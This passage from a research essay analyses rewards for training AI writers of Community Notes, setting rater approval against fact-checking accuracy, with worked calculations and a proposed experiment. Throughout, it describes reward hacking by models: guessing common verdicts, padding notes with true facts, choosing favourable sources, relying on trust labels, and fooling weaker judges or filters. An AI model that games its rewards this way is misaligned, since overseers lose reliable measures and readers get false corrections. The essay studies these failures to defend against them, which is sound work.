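With the same β, averaging the reward models doesn't increase the real gain (measured by the score volunteers would give, not by accuracy), but it produces that gain with much less change to the model. The developer also gets a more realistic forecast of how volunteers will rate the notes. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the reward models would share some errors.

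### The missing experiment

A bridging reward would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could train two note writers from the same model on the same posts, rewarding one for the simulated jury's average rating and the other for the bridging score. Fact-checkers would then grade notes from both writers and the original model, without knowing which model wrote which note. If training raised the share of notes with a factual error from 5% to 10%, checking about 430 notes from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

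The researchers should repeat the test with several values of β. They could also run it with and without the source text in the jury's input, to see how much of any damage comes from the jury being unable to check the evidence. Outside the live platform, volunteers with opposing views could rate a sample of the notes with the links included. Comparing their ratings with the fact-checkers' grades would show whether the volunteers catch the errors that the simulated jury rewards.

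## How would a reward for accuracy differ?

In that experiment, fact-checkers would grade the notes after training. An accuracy reward would apply a similar check during training, so a draft would score well if its claims were true and its sources supported them, whatever raters thought of it. A program has to do this checking, and it needs something to check the draft against. Researchers have tried professional fact-checkers' verdicts, pages found by a search engine, the page a text cites, and later events. They trained models to answer questions, judge claims or make forecasts, so their results apply only roughly to notes.

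### Matching a fact-checker's verdict

A note writer first has to decide whether a post is false, and professional fact-checkers have published thousands of such decisions. The AVeriTeC dataset contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organizations, each claim with one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. In training, a model researches a claim, gives a verdict, and earns a point if the verdict matches the fact-checkers'.

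In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a reward of this kind. The model first learned to imitate 4,361 successful investigations. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on claims it didn't reliably get right, with up to 30 searches and page visits for each. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checkers' websites and anything published after the claim, so that the model couldn't earn the reward by looking up the answer. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC from 66.2% to 75.4%.

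A model can also game this reward by guessing. About 57% of AVeriTeC's training claims are refuted, so a model that always answers "refuted" is right more than half the time without reading anything. When Wang and colleagues used a plain reward for correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 71.6%, but macro-F1 fell from 46.5 to 37.8. Macro-F1 counts all four verdicts equally, however rare, so the model probably got better at the common verdicts and worse at recognizing conflicting or insufficient evidence. Giving the rarer verdicts more weight and adding a small bonus for efficient research raised macro-F1 to 52.2.

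A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A note that dates the flooded runway photo to nine years ago instead of six still correctly judges the post false. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for the verdict alone. It got 64.2% of verdicts right, but only 35.4% of its answers had both a correct verdict and adequate evidence. When they added rewards for asking and answering questions much as human annotators had, the two figures rose to 70.3% and 46.4%.

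*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward. The model gets no credit for correctly judging a claim supported or refuted unless it finds more than half of the evidence that annotators listed, and it gets full credit only if it finds all of that evidence. But someone has to list the evidence first, and nobody has done that for a new post. *MARCH* (2026) identifies two general limits on rewards of this type: expert answers are scarce in specialized fields, and an automatic checker can't reason better than the model that runs it.

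### Checking each claim

A program can instead split a text into separate claims and check each one. The runway note contains two claims, that the photo shows flooding from six years ago and that a news agency published it at the time. A search engine finds pages about each claim, and a language model judges whether they support it. The verdict therefore depends on which pages the search engine finds and how the model interprets them.

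Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, based their reward on VeriScore, an existing tool that works this way:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail and μ is the weight on preference.

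They added the preference term because a model can raise the first two terms with facts that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the reward covered only the share of supported claims, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's answers 43.5% of the time. Adding a bonus for detail reduced this to 36.9%, and replacing that bonus with the preference term raised it to 54.4%.

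Padding could be even more of a problem in a short note, as the first term of their formula shows:

| Note | Supported claims | All claims | F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two true claims | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| One true claim and one false | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus eight true facts about the airport | 9 | 10 | 0.82 |

The padded note scores highest even though half of its correction is false. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, addresses a related problem by grouping claims that repeat each other and weighting each group by its relevance to the answer.

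*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare the whole answer with pages from a web search. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so adding true facts can't make up for a false one. But an answer with a false claim can still earn the reward if none of the pages mentions the subject, which is likely in the first hour after a news event. Saying very little is also the safest way to avoid contradiction. The paper's model learned to give short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak.

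Both of these rewards treat an error that any reader would notice the same as one that nobody would. For notes, the unnoticed errors matter more, because volunteers can vote down notes with obvious ones. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well people spot errors in answers about images, then penalized their model more for mistakes on the questions where people did worst. This raised accuracy on questions with hard-to-spot errors by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points compared with a reward for accuracy alone.

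### Checking the cited page

A check that requires less work is to have a language model read only the page that a note links to and judge whether it supports each sentence of the note. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a similar test in training, checking each sentence of a model's reasoning against the evidence. The check would catch the vaccine note that linked to a general page about heart disease. It should also catch a note that misreads page 212 of a budget report, as long as the model is given that page.

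The weakness is that the writer chooses the page its note is checked against. To support a false rumor, it could search until it found a blog repeating the rumor, then paraphrase the blog closely. Every sentence in the note would be supported, but the note would be false. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for cheating that becomes possible when research agents can influence which sources are used to compute their reward.

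Rating each source's reliability may not solve this, because a model can learn to rely on the rating instead of reading the evidence. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swapped the "high" and "low" trust labels on sources while leaving all the text unchanged. The swap changed 10.5% of Qwen3-8B's confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after it, although trust was not part of the reward. In their training data, every claim that had a low-trust source was false, so the model could learn to call such claims false from the label alone.

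Most changed verdicts switched to or from "not enough information", which is a reasonable response to weaker sources. Outright reversals became rarer. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no consistent increase. Su and colleagues also trained on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped. This reduced the problem in the smaller model in most tests but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

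### Scoring confidence against later events

Forecasting researchers use a reward that encourages a writer to say "probably" when that is the honest answer, which none of these checks does. The model states a probability that something will happen. Once the outcome is known, the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average penalty is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model with this penalty.

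If a claim has a probability *q* of being true and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The model can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to state the real probability. In the earlier example, the writer's evidence about a photo's age is right 70% of the time. Its average penalty would be 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.21 for stating 70%, whereas an approval reward favored the confident version of the note.

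Other scoring rules have the same best strategy, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that they can still give a model different training signals. Under the logarithmic rule, for instance, the penalty for a false claim doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 when the stated confidence rises from 90% to 99%. The Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

This reward checks claims against later events, and a note writer can't change a certified vote count. It could still avoid penalties by making only nearly certain claims, for which *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero. It could also report 70% confidence to the scoring program while stating the claim as fact in the note, so the program would need to estimate confidence from the note's wording.

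The larger obstacle is that most notes don't depend on a later event that could show whether they are right. The age of the runway photo, for example, is already settled, and someone has to look it up. Where there is an event, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the reward comes late and that a single outcome can be misleading. Events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen about 30% of the time, and rewarding a model on one result can teach it to rationalize that result. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models trained on outcomes for long enough may drift toward forecasts near 0% or 100%.

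### What happens to the answers?

A model can make fewer errors by getting more answers right or by answering less often, and how often it answers depends on the reward for staying silent. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing has a positive expected reward if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer scores −*c* instead of −1, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*), so a penalty of 4 would make a note writer stay silent unless its note was at least 80% likely to be right. This scheme supplies a reward for writing nothing, which the RLCF proposal leaves unspecified.

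Error rates fell sharply in the main experiments:

| Experiment | Task | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Long answers | 55.0% | 31.9% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Short answers | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | Short answers, with retrieved documents | 54.1% | 18.8% |
| Wei and colleagues | Short answers, from memory | 53.1% | 20.5% |

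(For long answers, the figures are the share of claims that the evidence didn't support. For short answers, they are the share of wrong answers. The second and third rows use Qwen3-8B and the others Llama-3.1-8B.)

The models also made fewer claims. In the biographies that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, because the model mostly removed incorrect ones. With retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' model answered "I don't know" about 37% of the time, up from 8%, and still gave more correct answers than before. Without documents, it gave slightly fewer correct answers. When Wei and colleagues scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped saying it, and 47.7% of its answers were wrong even with the documents.

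Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried something closer to an approval reward, a language model's rating of each answer's overall quality. The share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The increase is small, and a language model's rating differs from agreement among Community Notes raters with opposing views. But training on the same questions with a reward for accuracy cut the share of incorrect claims by more than 20 percentage points.

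Another team later trained several models with both claim-checking rewards and got less encouraging results (Luo, Peng and colleagues, *Only Say What You Know*, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 on a score that combines accuracy with the number of supported facts, but Qwen3-8B stayed within half a point of its original 65.6. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier results, since a model that makes fewer mistakes by saying less gains less on it. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain when unsure cut its score to 30.2. Another way of training models to abstain has done less harm. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), fine-tuning models to question their own answers before committing to them reduced false statements by 10–53% and recall by at most 6%.

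Language models did most of the grading in these experiments. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human validation and that a model trained against one checking system may learn that system's quirks.

### Four notes under two rewards

Suppose a note writer writes four notes. The first correctly dates the runway photo. The second corrects the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count, which many people on one side want to believe. The third misreads a long official report but sounds authoritative. The fourth appears under an obvious joke about the flood and explains, with a good source, that submarines can't land at airports.

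The jury for the approval reward has equal numbers from two sides and the global mean is 0.4, so the reward is the average predicted rating minus 0.4. The accuracy reward is 1 for a true note, −1 for a false note and 0 for no note, and its checker makes no mistakes.

| Note | Rating, side 1 | Rating, side 2 | Approval reward | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and welcome to both sides | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 1 |
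| True and unwelcome to one side | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1 |
| False but persuasive | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.45 | −1 |
| True but unnecessary | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 1 |

The approval reward ranks the false note first and scores the vote-count note well below the 0.40 needed for display. The accuracy reward corrects both mistakes in training, so the model would learn to write the vote-count note. Volunteers could still keep that note from appearing, as they did with the real corrections in Los Angeles.

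The accuracy reward fails on the submarine note, which earns as much as the note about the runway photo and more than writing nothing. Training could make this worse, because stating obvious truths is the safest way to earn a point. The model would learn to look for jokes and trivial posts to correct, even though raters often give such notes low ratings. A reward based on fact-checkers' verdicts would help a little, because fact-checkers rarely check jokes.

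Neither reward deals well with omission. The shorter runway note, which leaves out that the airport did flood last night, contains only true statements, so it gets full marks for accuracy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering a checklist of relevant facts as well as for being truthful. But it builds the checklist from facts already stored in the original model, which wouldn't include last night's weather.

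A real checker makes mistakes too. If it catches 80% of false notes and wrongly fails 10% of true ones, a false note earns −0.6 on average and a true one earns 0.8, so true notes still earn more. Mistakes become a problem when they follow a pattern. If the checker always passes notes that cite long PDFs, a false note with a long PDF earns 1 every time, and training will make such notes more common, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

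### Who should decide what is true?

Li and colleagues argue for rewarding approval because large parts of the public don't trust professional fact-checkers, and because people trust Community Notes based on who evaluates the notes, regardless of who writes them. A reward based on fact-checkers' verdicts would bring back the authority that many users reject. A reward based on a search engine and a language model would give that authority to the companies behind them.

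This argument is stronger for deciding which notes to display than for deciding how to train a writer. Volunteers could still have the final vote, whichever reward was used to train the writer. But X's own program writes so many of the proposed notes that any bias in its accuracy checker would affect which corrections volunteers got to vote on. Distrust of fact-checkers also has limits, since notes that cite them are more likely than average to reach Helpful status.

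A second argument for approval is that a useful note has to do more than avoid mistakes. Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, point out that raters may reject an accurate note because it leaves out important context, answers the wrong claim, or lacks the evidence they expect. Their system lists what is missing or disputed before it searches. Human evaluators preferred its notes to volunteers' Helpful notes in 69% of comparisons, mainly because the system's notes covered the context better. A reward based on checking claims one at a time wouldn't credit that better coverage. But Singh and colleagues also warn that Helpful status can reflect a fluent style, and they had evaluators score factuality, completeness and helpfulness separately.

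Li and colleagues also expect notes with broad appeal to inform people even on contentious subjects. By the same reasoning, a correction that half its readers dismiss will do little to inform that half. It might still help undecided people, who may be more common among a post's readers than among the volunteers who rate notes.

Critics of relying on agreement among raters worry most about contentious subjects. DiResta and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that political disagreement can keep even a factual correction from appearing. A reward for raters' approval would carry the same weakness into training.

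Wu and colleagues conclude that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy, which is a different problem. If both sides make that mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that a note is accurate. Suppose 80% of proposed notes are accurate, and each side approves 80% of the accurate ones and 30% of the others. If the two sides make their mistakes independently, a note that both approve has a 97% chance of being accurate. If they always make the same mistakes, the second side's approval adds nothing, and the chance is 91%.

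An automatic checker can share the writer's errors in the same way, especially if both are versions of one model. *MARCH* tries to prevent this kind of problem by giving its writing and checking agents different information. Checkers also seem to be weakest on disputed facts, where the critics most want accuracy to count. Wang and colleagues' trained model got three-quarters of AVeriTeC's verdicts right, but its macro-F1 of 52.2 suggests that it still did badly on the rarer verdicts, including the one for claims with conflicting evidence.

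## Can approval and accuracy be rewarded together?

A developer could score each draft note for approval and accuracy, then combine the two scores into one reward. Approval is the predicted average rating from a balanced jury, and accuracy is a checker's estimate of the chance that every claim in the note is true. Suppose a note writer writes two drafts about the same post. One is persuasive but false, and scores 0.9 for approval and 0.2 for accuracy. The other is plain but true, and scores 0.6 for approval and 0.95 for accuracy. Which draft training favors depends on how the developer combines the scores.

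### A sum, a gate and a limit

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, where *w* is the weight on accuracy:

$$R = w \cdot \text{accuracy} + (1-w) \cdot \text{approval}$$

With *w* at 0.2, the false draft earns 0.76 and the true one 0.67, so training favors the false one. The true draft earns more only if *w* exceeds about 0.29. If the true draft scored just 0.3 for approval, as might happen with a correction that one political side rejects, *w* would have to exceed 0.44. A developer who chose *w* by testing it on notes about fake photographs could therefore still reward false notes about elections.

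A gate gives a draft its approval score if its accuracy reaches a threshold and zero otherwise, so approval can't make up for accuracy below the threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the false draft earns 0 and the true one earns 0.6.

A developer could also maximize average approval while keeping the writer's average error rate under a limit. One way is to subtract a penalty for each expected error and raise the penalty whenever the error rate exceeds the limit. This is a weighted sum whose weight adjusts automatically. The true draft has a 5% chance of containing an error and the false one 80%, so if the writer faced this choice on every post, a 10% limit would let it submit the false draft on one post in fifteen. Training would push it to make as many errors as the limit allows, and to make them where they gain the most approval, which is on posts where the truth is least popular.

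| Reward | False draft | True draft | Result of full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 0.90 | 0.60 | False draft 400 times as likely |
| Sum, *w* = 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.67 | False draft 6 times as likely |
| Sum, *w* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.78 | True draft 90 times as likely |
| Gate at 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | True draft 160,000 times as likely |
| 10% limit on errors | – | – | False draft on 1 post in 15 |

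(The drafts start out equally likely, and the drift penalty β is 0.05.)

The developer also has to choose the reward for writing nothing. If that reward is 0 under the gate, a writer that is unsure of its facts loses nothing by submitting a draft. If it is 0.45, a draft with approval of 0.6 is worth submitting only when it has a 75% chance of passing, but a draft with approval of 0.9 needs only a 50% chance. Giving each passing draft a reward of 1 plus a fifth of its approval score would remove most of this difference. With a reward of 0.8 for writing nothing, the two drafts would need a 71% and a 68% chance.

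Researchers have trained models on sums of several reward scores for other tasks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added scores for accuracy, detail and preference, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* includes a preference model's score among its rewards to keep answers readable. However, one score can outweigh another, and in a note writer the outweighed score could be accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a summed reward in which relevance contributed little, and finds that the reward rose with the number of true but off-topic claims.

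*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, replaces a sum with a smooth gate. The reward is a correctness score plus points for good habits, such as grounding an answer in evidence, and those points shrink towards nothing as correctness falls. With approval in place of the good habits, the formula would be

$$R = A + \frac{A}{1+e^{-A}} \cdot H$$

where *A* is accuracy and *H* is approval. The false draft would earn 0.30 and the true one 1.36.

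Chen, Asai and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing accuracy reward that didn't include approval. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the quality of answers, fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9. A graded reward based on individual claims lowered it to 42.2. So a strict accuracy reward doesn't necessarily make answers less appealing.

### When the accuracy checker is wrong

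A gate, like a plain accuracy reward, handles the checker's random errors well but not its systematic ones. For example, the checker might misread a long report cited in the false draft and give that draft an accuracy score of 0.85, or it might underrate the true draft at 0.70 because little has been written on the subject.

| Checker's mistake | Sum, *w* = 0.5 (false, true) | Gate at 0.8 (false, true) |
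|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55, 0.78 | 0, 0.60 |
| Overrates the false draft | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Underrates the true draft | 0.55, 0.65 | 0, 0 |

When the checker overrates the false draft, both rewards favor that draft, but the gate's margin is three times as large. If one draft in a thousand is like the false one and the rest are like the true one, full training with β at 0.05 would raise the share of false drafts to 29% under the gate and 0.7% under the sum. This is because the gate rewards only approval once a draft has cleared the threshold. The smooth gate continues to reward accuracy above the threshold, so it does better here and scores the two drafts almost equally, at 1.39 and 1.36.

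When the checker underrates the true draft, a reward that adds approval and accuracy scores still ranks it above the false one. A reward that counts approval only if the draft passes the accuracy check gives the true draft nothing, and any reward for writing no note would then teach the model not to write it. This is most likely to happen on disputed subjects, where checkers seem to be weakest.

A limit on the average error rate also depends on the checker, but people can estimate an average by examining a few hundred notes. If they find more errors than the checker did, the developer can tighten the limit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) mention such methods, known generally as constrained optimization, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but don't test them. They expect debate between models to hold up better as models become more capable.

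### Helping raters check notes

Approval would be a better reward if raters caught more errors. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters an AI critic that checks a note's sources and looks for counterevidence, with a second AI to defend the note. They don't test this, but there have been several experiments on similar tasks.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied the people most like opposed Community Notes raters. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical. They judged factual claims before and after questioning two AI debaters, who argued opposite sides and cited sources. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the skeptics. A single AI adviser, assigned the correct side half the time, didn't help overall. But each task took about 11 minutes. AI notes in Li and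 Bakker's trial received a median of 22 ratings, which would take volunteers about four hours in total at that rate.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied a task closer to rating a note. People judged whether single sentences written by an AI were accurate, either unaided or with one of nine kinds of AI help. On the 280 sentences where the study's AI checker was least confident, unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quotations from the sources raised this to 73.3%, but two opposing AI arguments brought no improvement.

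Showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict helped when the checker was right but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing only quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For Community Notes, this favors showing the relevant source passage next to the note, without an AI's opinion.

Even that benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues later tested a more practiced group, the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the checker's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. This may also apply to Community Notes, since many of its raters are already experienced.

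Jain and colleagues had more success dividing the work between a program and people. Their automated checker alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when they accepted the checker's verdict if it was confident and otherwise used the majority view of people who had seen the quotations. A developer could build an accuracy reward the same way, with people checking only the drafts the checker is unsure about. People couldn't check every such draft during training, but they could check enough to retrain the checker.

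A simulated jury might not benefit from debate as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately people and AI judges assessed claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help.

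Debate can also be part of training. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

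The critic can also fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of critiques, the critic won almost every time by writing more, so they limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. They tested only mathematics, where any flaw is in the solution itself. A critic of notes would need to open the sources, and the judge would need to see the passages the critic quoted.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check, instead of each arguing to win. This improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average. For the flooded runway note, one such point might be the date on the news agency's page, which a volunteer could check in seconds.

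### Averaging reward models and limiting drift

On other tasks, researchers have found that averaging reward models makes the models' mistakes harder to exploit. But in their proof, Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave for future work the biases that all the models share.

Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, combining a part of 0.06 that all the models share, such as a tendency to overrate confident wording, and an independent part of 0.08. (The total is the square root of the sum of the parts' squares.) Averaging 16 models reduces the total to 0.063, but adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.06. Even an average with no error would give the persuasive false draft 0.9 for approval.

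A stronger drift penalty limits how far training can push the writer towards such drafts. Suppose 10% of a writer's drafts are like the false one and 90% like the true one, and the developer rewards only approval:

| Drift penalty β | False drafts after full training |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 1 | 13% |

The false drafts become more common at every setting. The penalty also limits useful changes, such as learning to cite better sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty works well alongside an accuracy reward. In one set of tests, tripling the penalty's weight, β, from 0.001 to 0.003 stopped their model from giving very short answers to avoid errors.

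### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for cases where nobody can look up the right answer. It scores a person's report by how much it helps to predict someone else's:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{other report} \mid \text{your report}) - \log P(\text{other report})$$

Suppose two volunteers each open a note's source and report whether it supports the note. Half of all sources do, and two honest readers agree 80% of the time. If the first reader answers "supports", the predicted chance that the second will too rises from 50% to 80%. The first reader then scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the second agrees, and log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, if the second disagrees. When the second reader is honest, an honest first reader averages 0.19, while one who always answers "supports" without looking averages −0.22.

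X has graded raters on how well they match the final verdict, which encourages them to guess what the majority will say. Peer prediction gives no credit for agreement that was predictable anyway, but raters can still raise their scores by coordinating. If two raters ignore the source and answer according to which party the note helps, their reports match perfectly. Once the scoring program has learned this pattern, each rater scores log(1/0.5), or 0.69, far more than honest readers do.

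In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used a score of this kind to train an 8-billion-parameter language model that earlier training had made deceptive. They trained it to prefer answers that helped predict other models' answers. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Using a language model of that size as a judge worked less well.

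The basic proof that the method rewards honesty assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, which is hardly true of Community Notes raters. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for people with differing beliefs, provided the group is large and representative. Neither proof covers collusion. The experiments used models answering questions, so they don't show whether the method would work with volunteers who care which side a note helps.

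### Filtering after training

An accuracy check at submission can stop a false note from reaching raters, but it doesn't make the writer less likely to produce one. X uses such checks in its own writer's screenshot filter and in the accuracy test for Collaborative Notes. Suppose a filter stops 80% of false drafts and wrongly stops 10% of true ones. If 30% of the writer's drafts are false, about 9% of the notes that get through will be false. If training on approval then raises the share of false drafts to 60%, 25% of the notes that get through will be false.

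Repeated attempts weaken a filter further. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, Collaborative Notes retries a failed draft up to ten times. If a check wrongly passes one false draft in ten, and the model keeps writing false drafts, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass in ten independent attempts.

The developer can use the filter's verdicts in training by giving zero reward to any draft that fails. The writer can then learn to avoid errors, but it can also learn to exploit the filter's weaknesses. It would therefore be safer to screen notes before submission with a separate check that played no part in training.

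### An experiment to measure the problem

To find out how much these rewards matter, researchers could train three note writers from the same model, on the same posts and for the same number of steps. One would learn from the simulated jury's bridging score, one from an accuracy reward and one from a gate that combines the two. The researchers would save a copy of each writer early, midway and late in training.

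They would then assign each new post at random to one of the nine copies, so that no note affected how people rated another. They would publish every note after the same delay, without filtering, and nobody would delete notes that were rated poorly. X could let volunteers rate the notes as usual but withhold them from the public until experts had checked them. Volunteers would still see some false notes, and should know that a trial was under way.

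The experts would see each post, note and source, but not the ratings or which writer wrote the note. They would mark notes that contained errors or left out something important. If about 9% of notes became Helpful, each copy would need to submit around 4,800 notes to get 430 approved, the sample size suggested earlier for comparing error rates.

The experts should check about as many notes that didn't become Helpful as notes that did. Suppose about 9% of a writer's notes become Helpful, and 10% of those are false. If 10% of its other notes are also false, raters approved true and false notes at the same rate. If 30% of the others are false, raters approved about 11% of the true notes and only 3% of the false ones. The approved notes have the same error rate in both cases, but in the first case the raters' choices did nothing to improve accuracy.

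Nine copies would need about 43,000 notes and 7,700 expert checks. X's program submitted roughly that many notes in June 2026. An outside team limited to 500 notes a day would need almost three months and, apparently, X's permission to train the writers. Miller and colleagues say they are working on a forum for comparing AI writing techniques directly, which could be a good place to run the trial.

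The most useful measure would be the accuracy of notes with similar helpfulness scores, say between 0.40 and 0.45, at each stage of training. Suppose 95% of the approval-trained writer's notes in that range are accurate early in training, but only 85% are accurate late in training. A score in that range would then be weaker evidence that a note is true, even if the writer's notes had become more accurate overall. A decline in all three writers would probably come from something they share, such as a change in the raters or the news. A decline in only the approval-trained writer would probably come from the reward, and the last copy saved before the decline would be the one to use.
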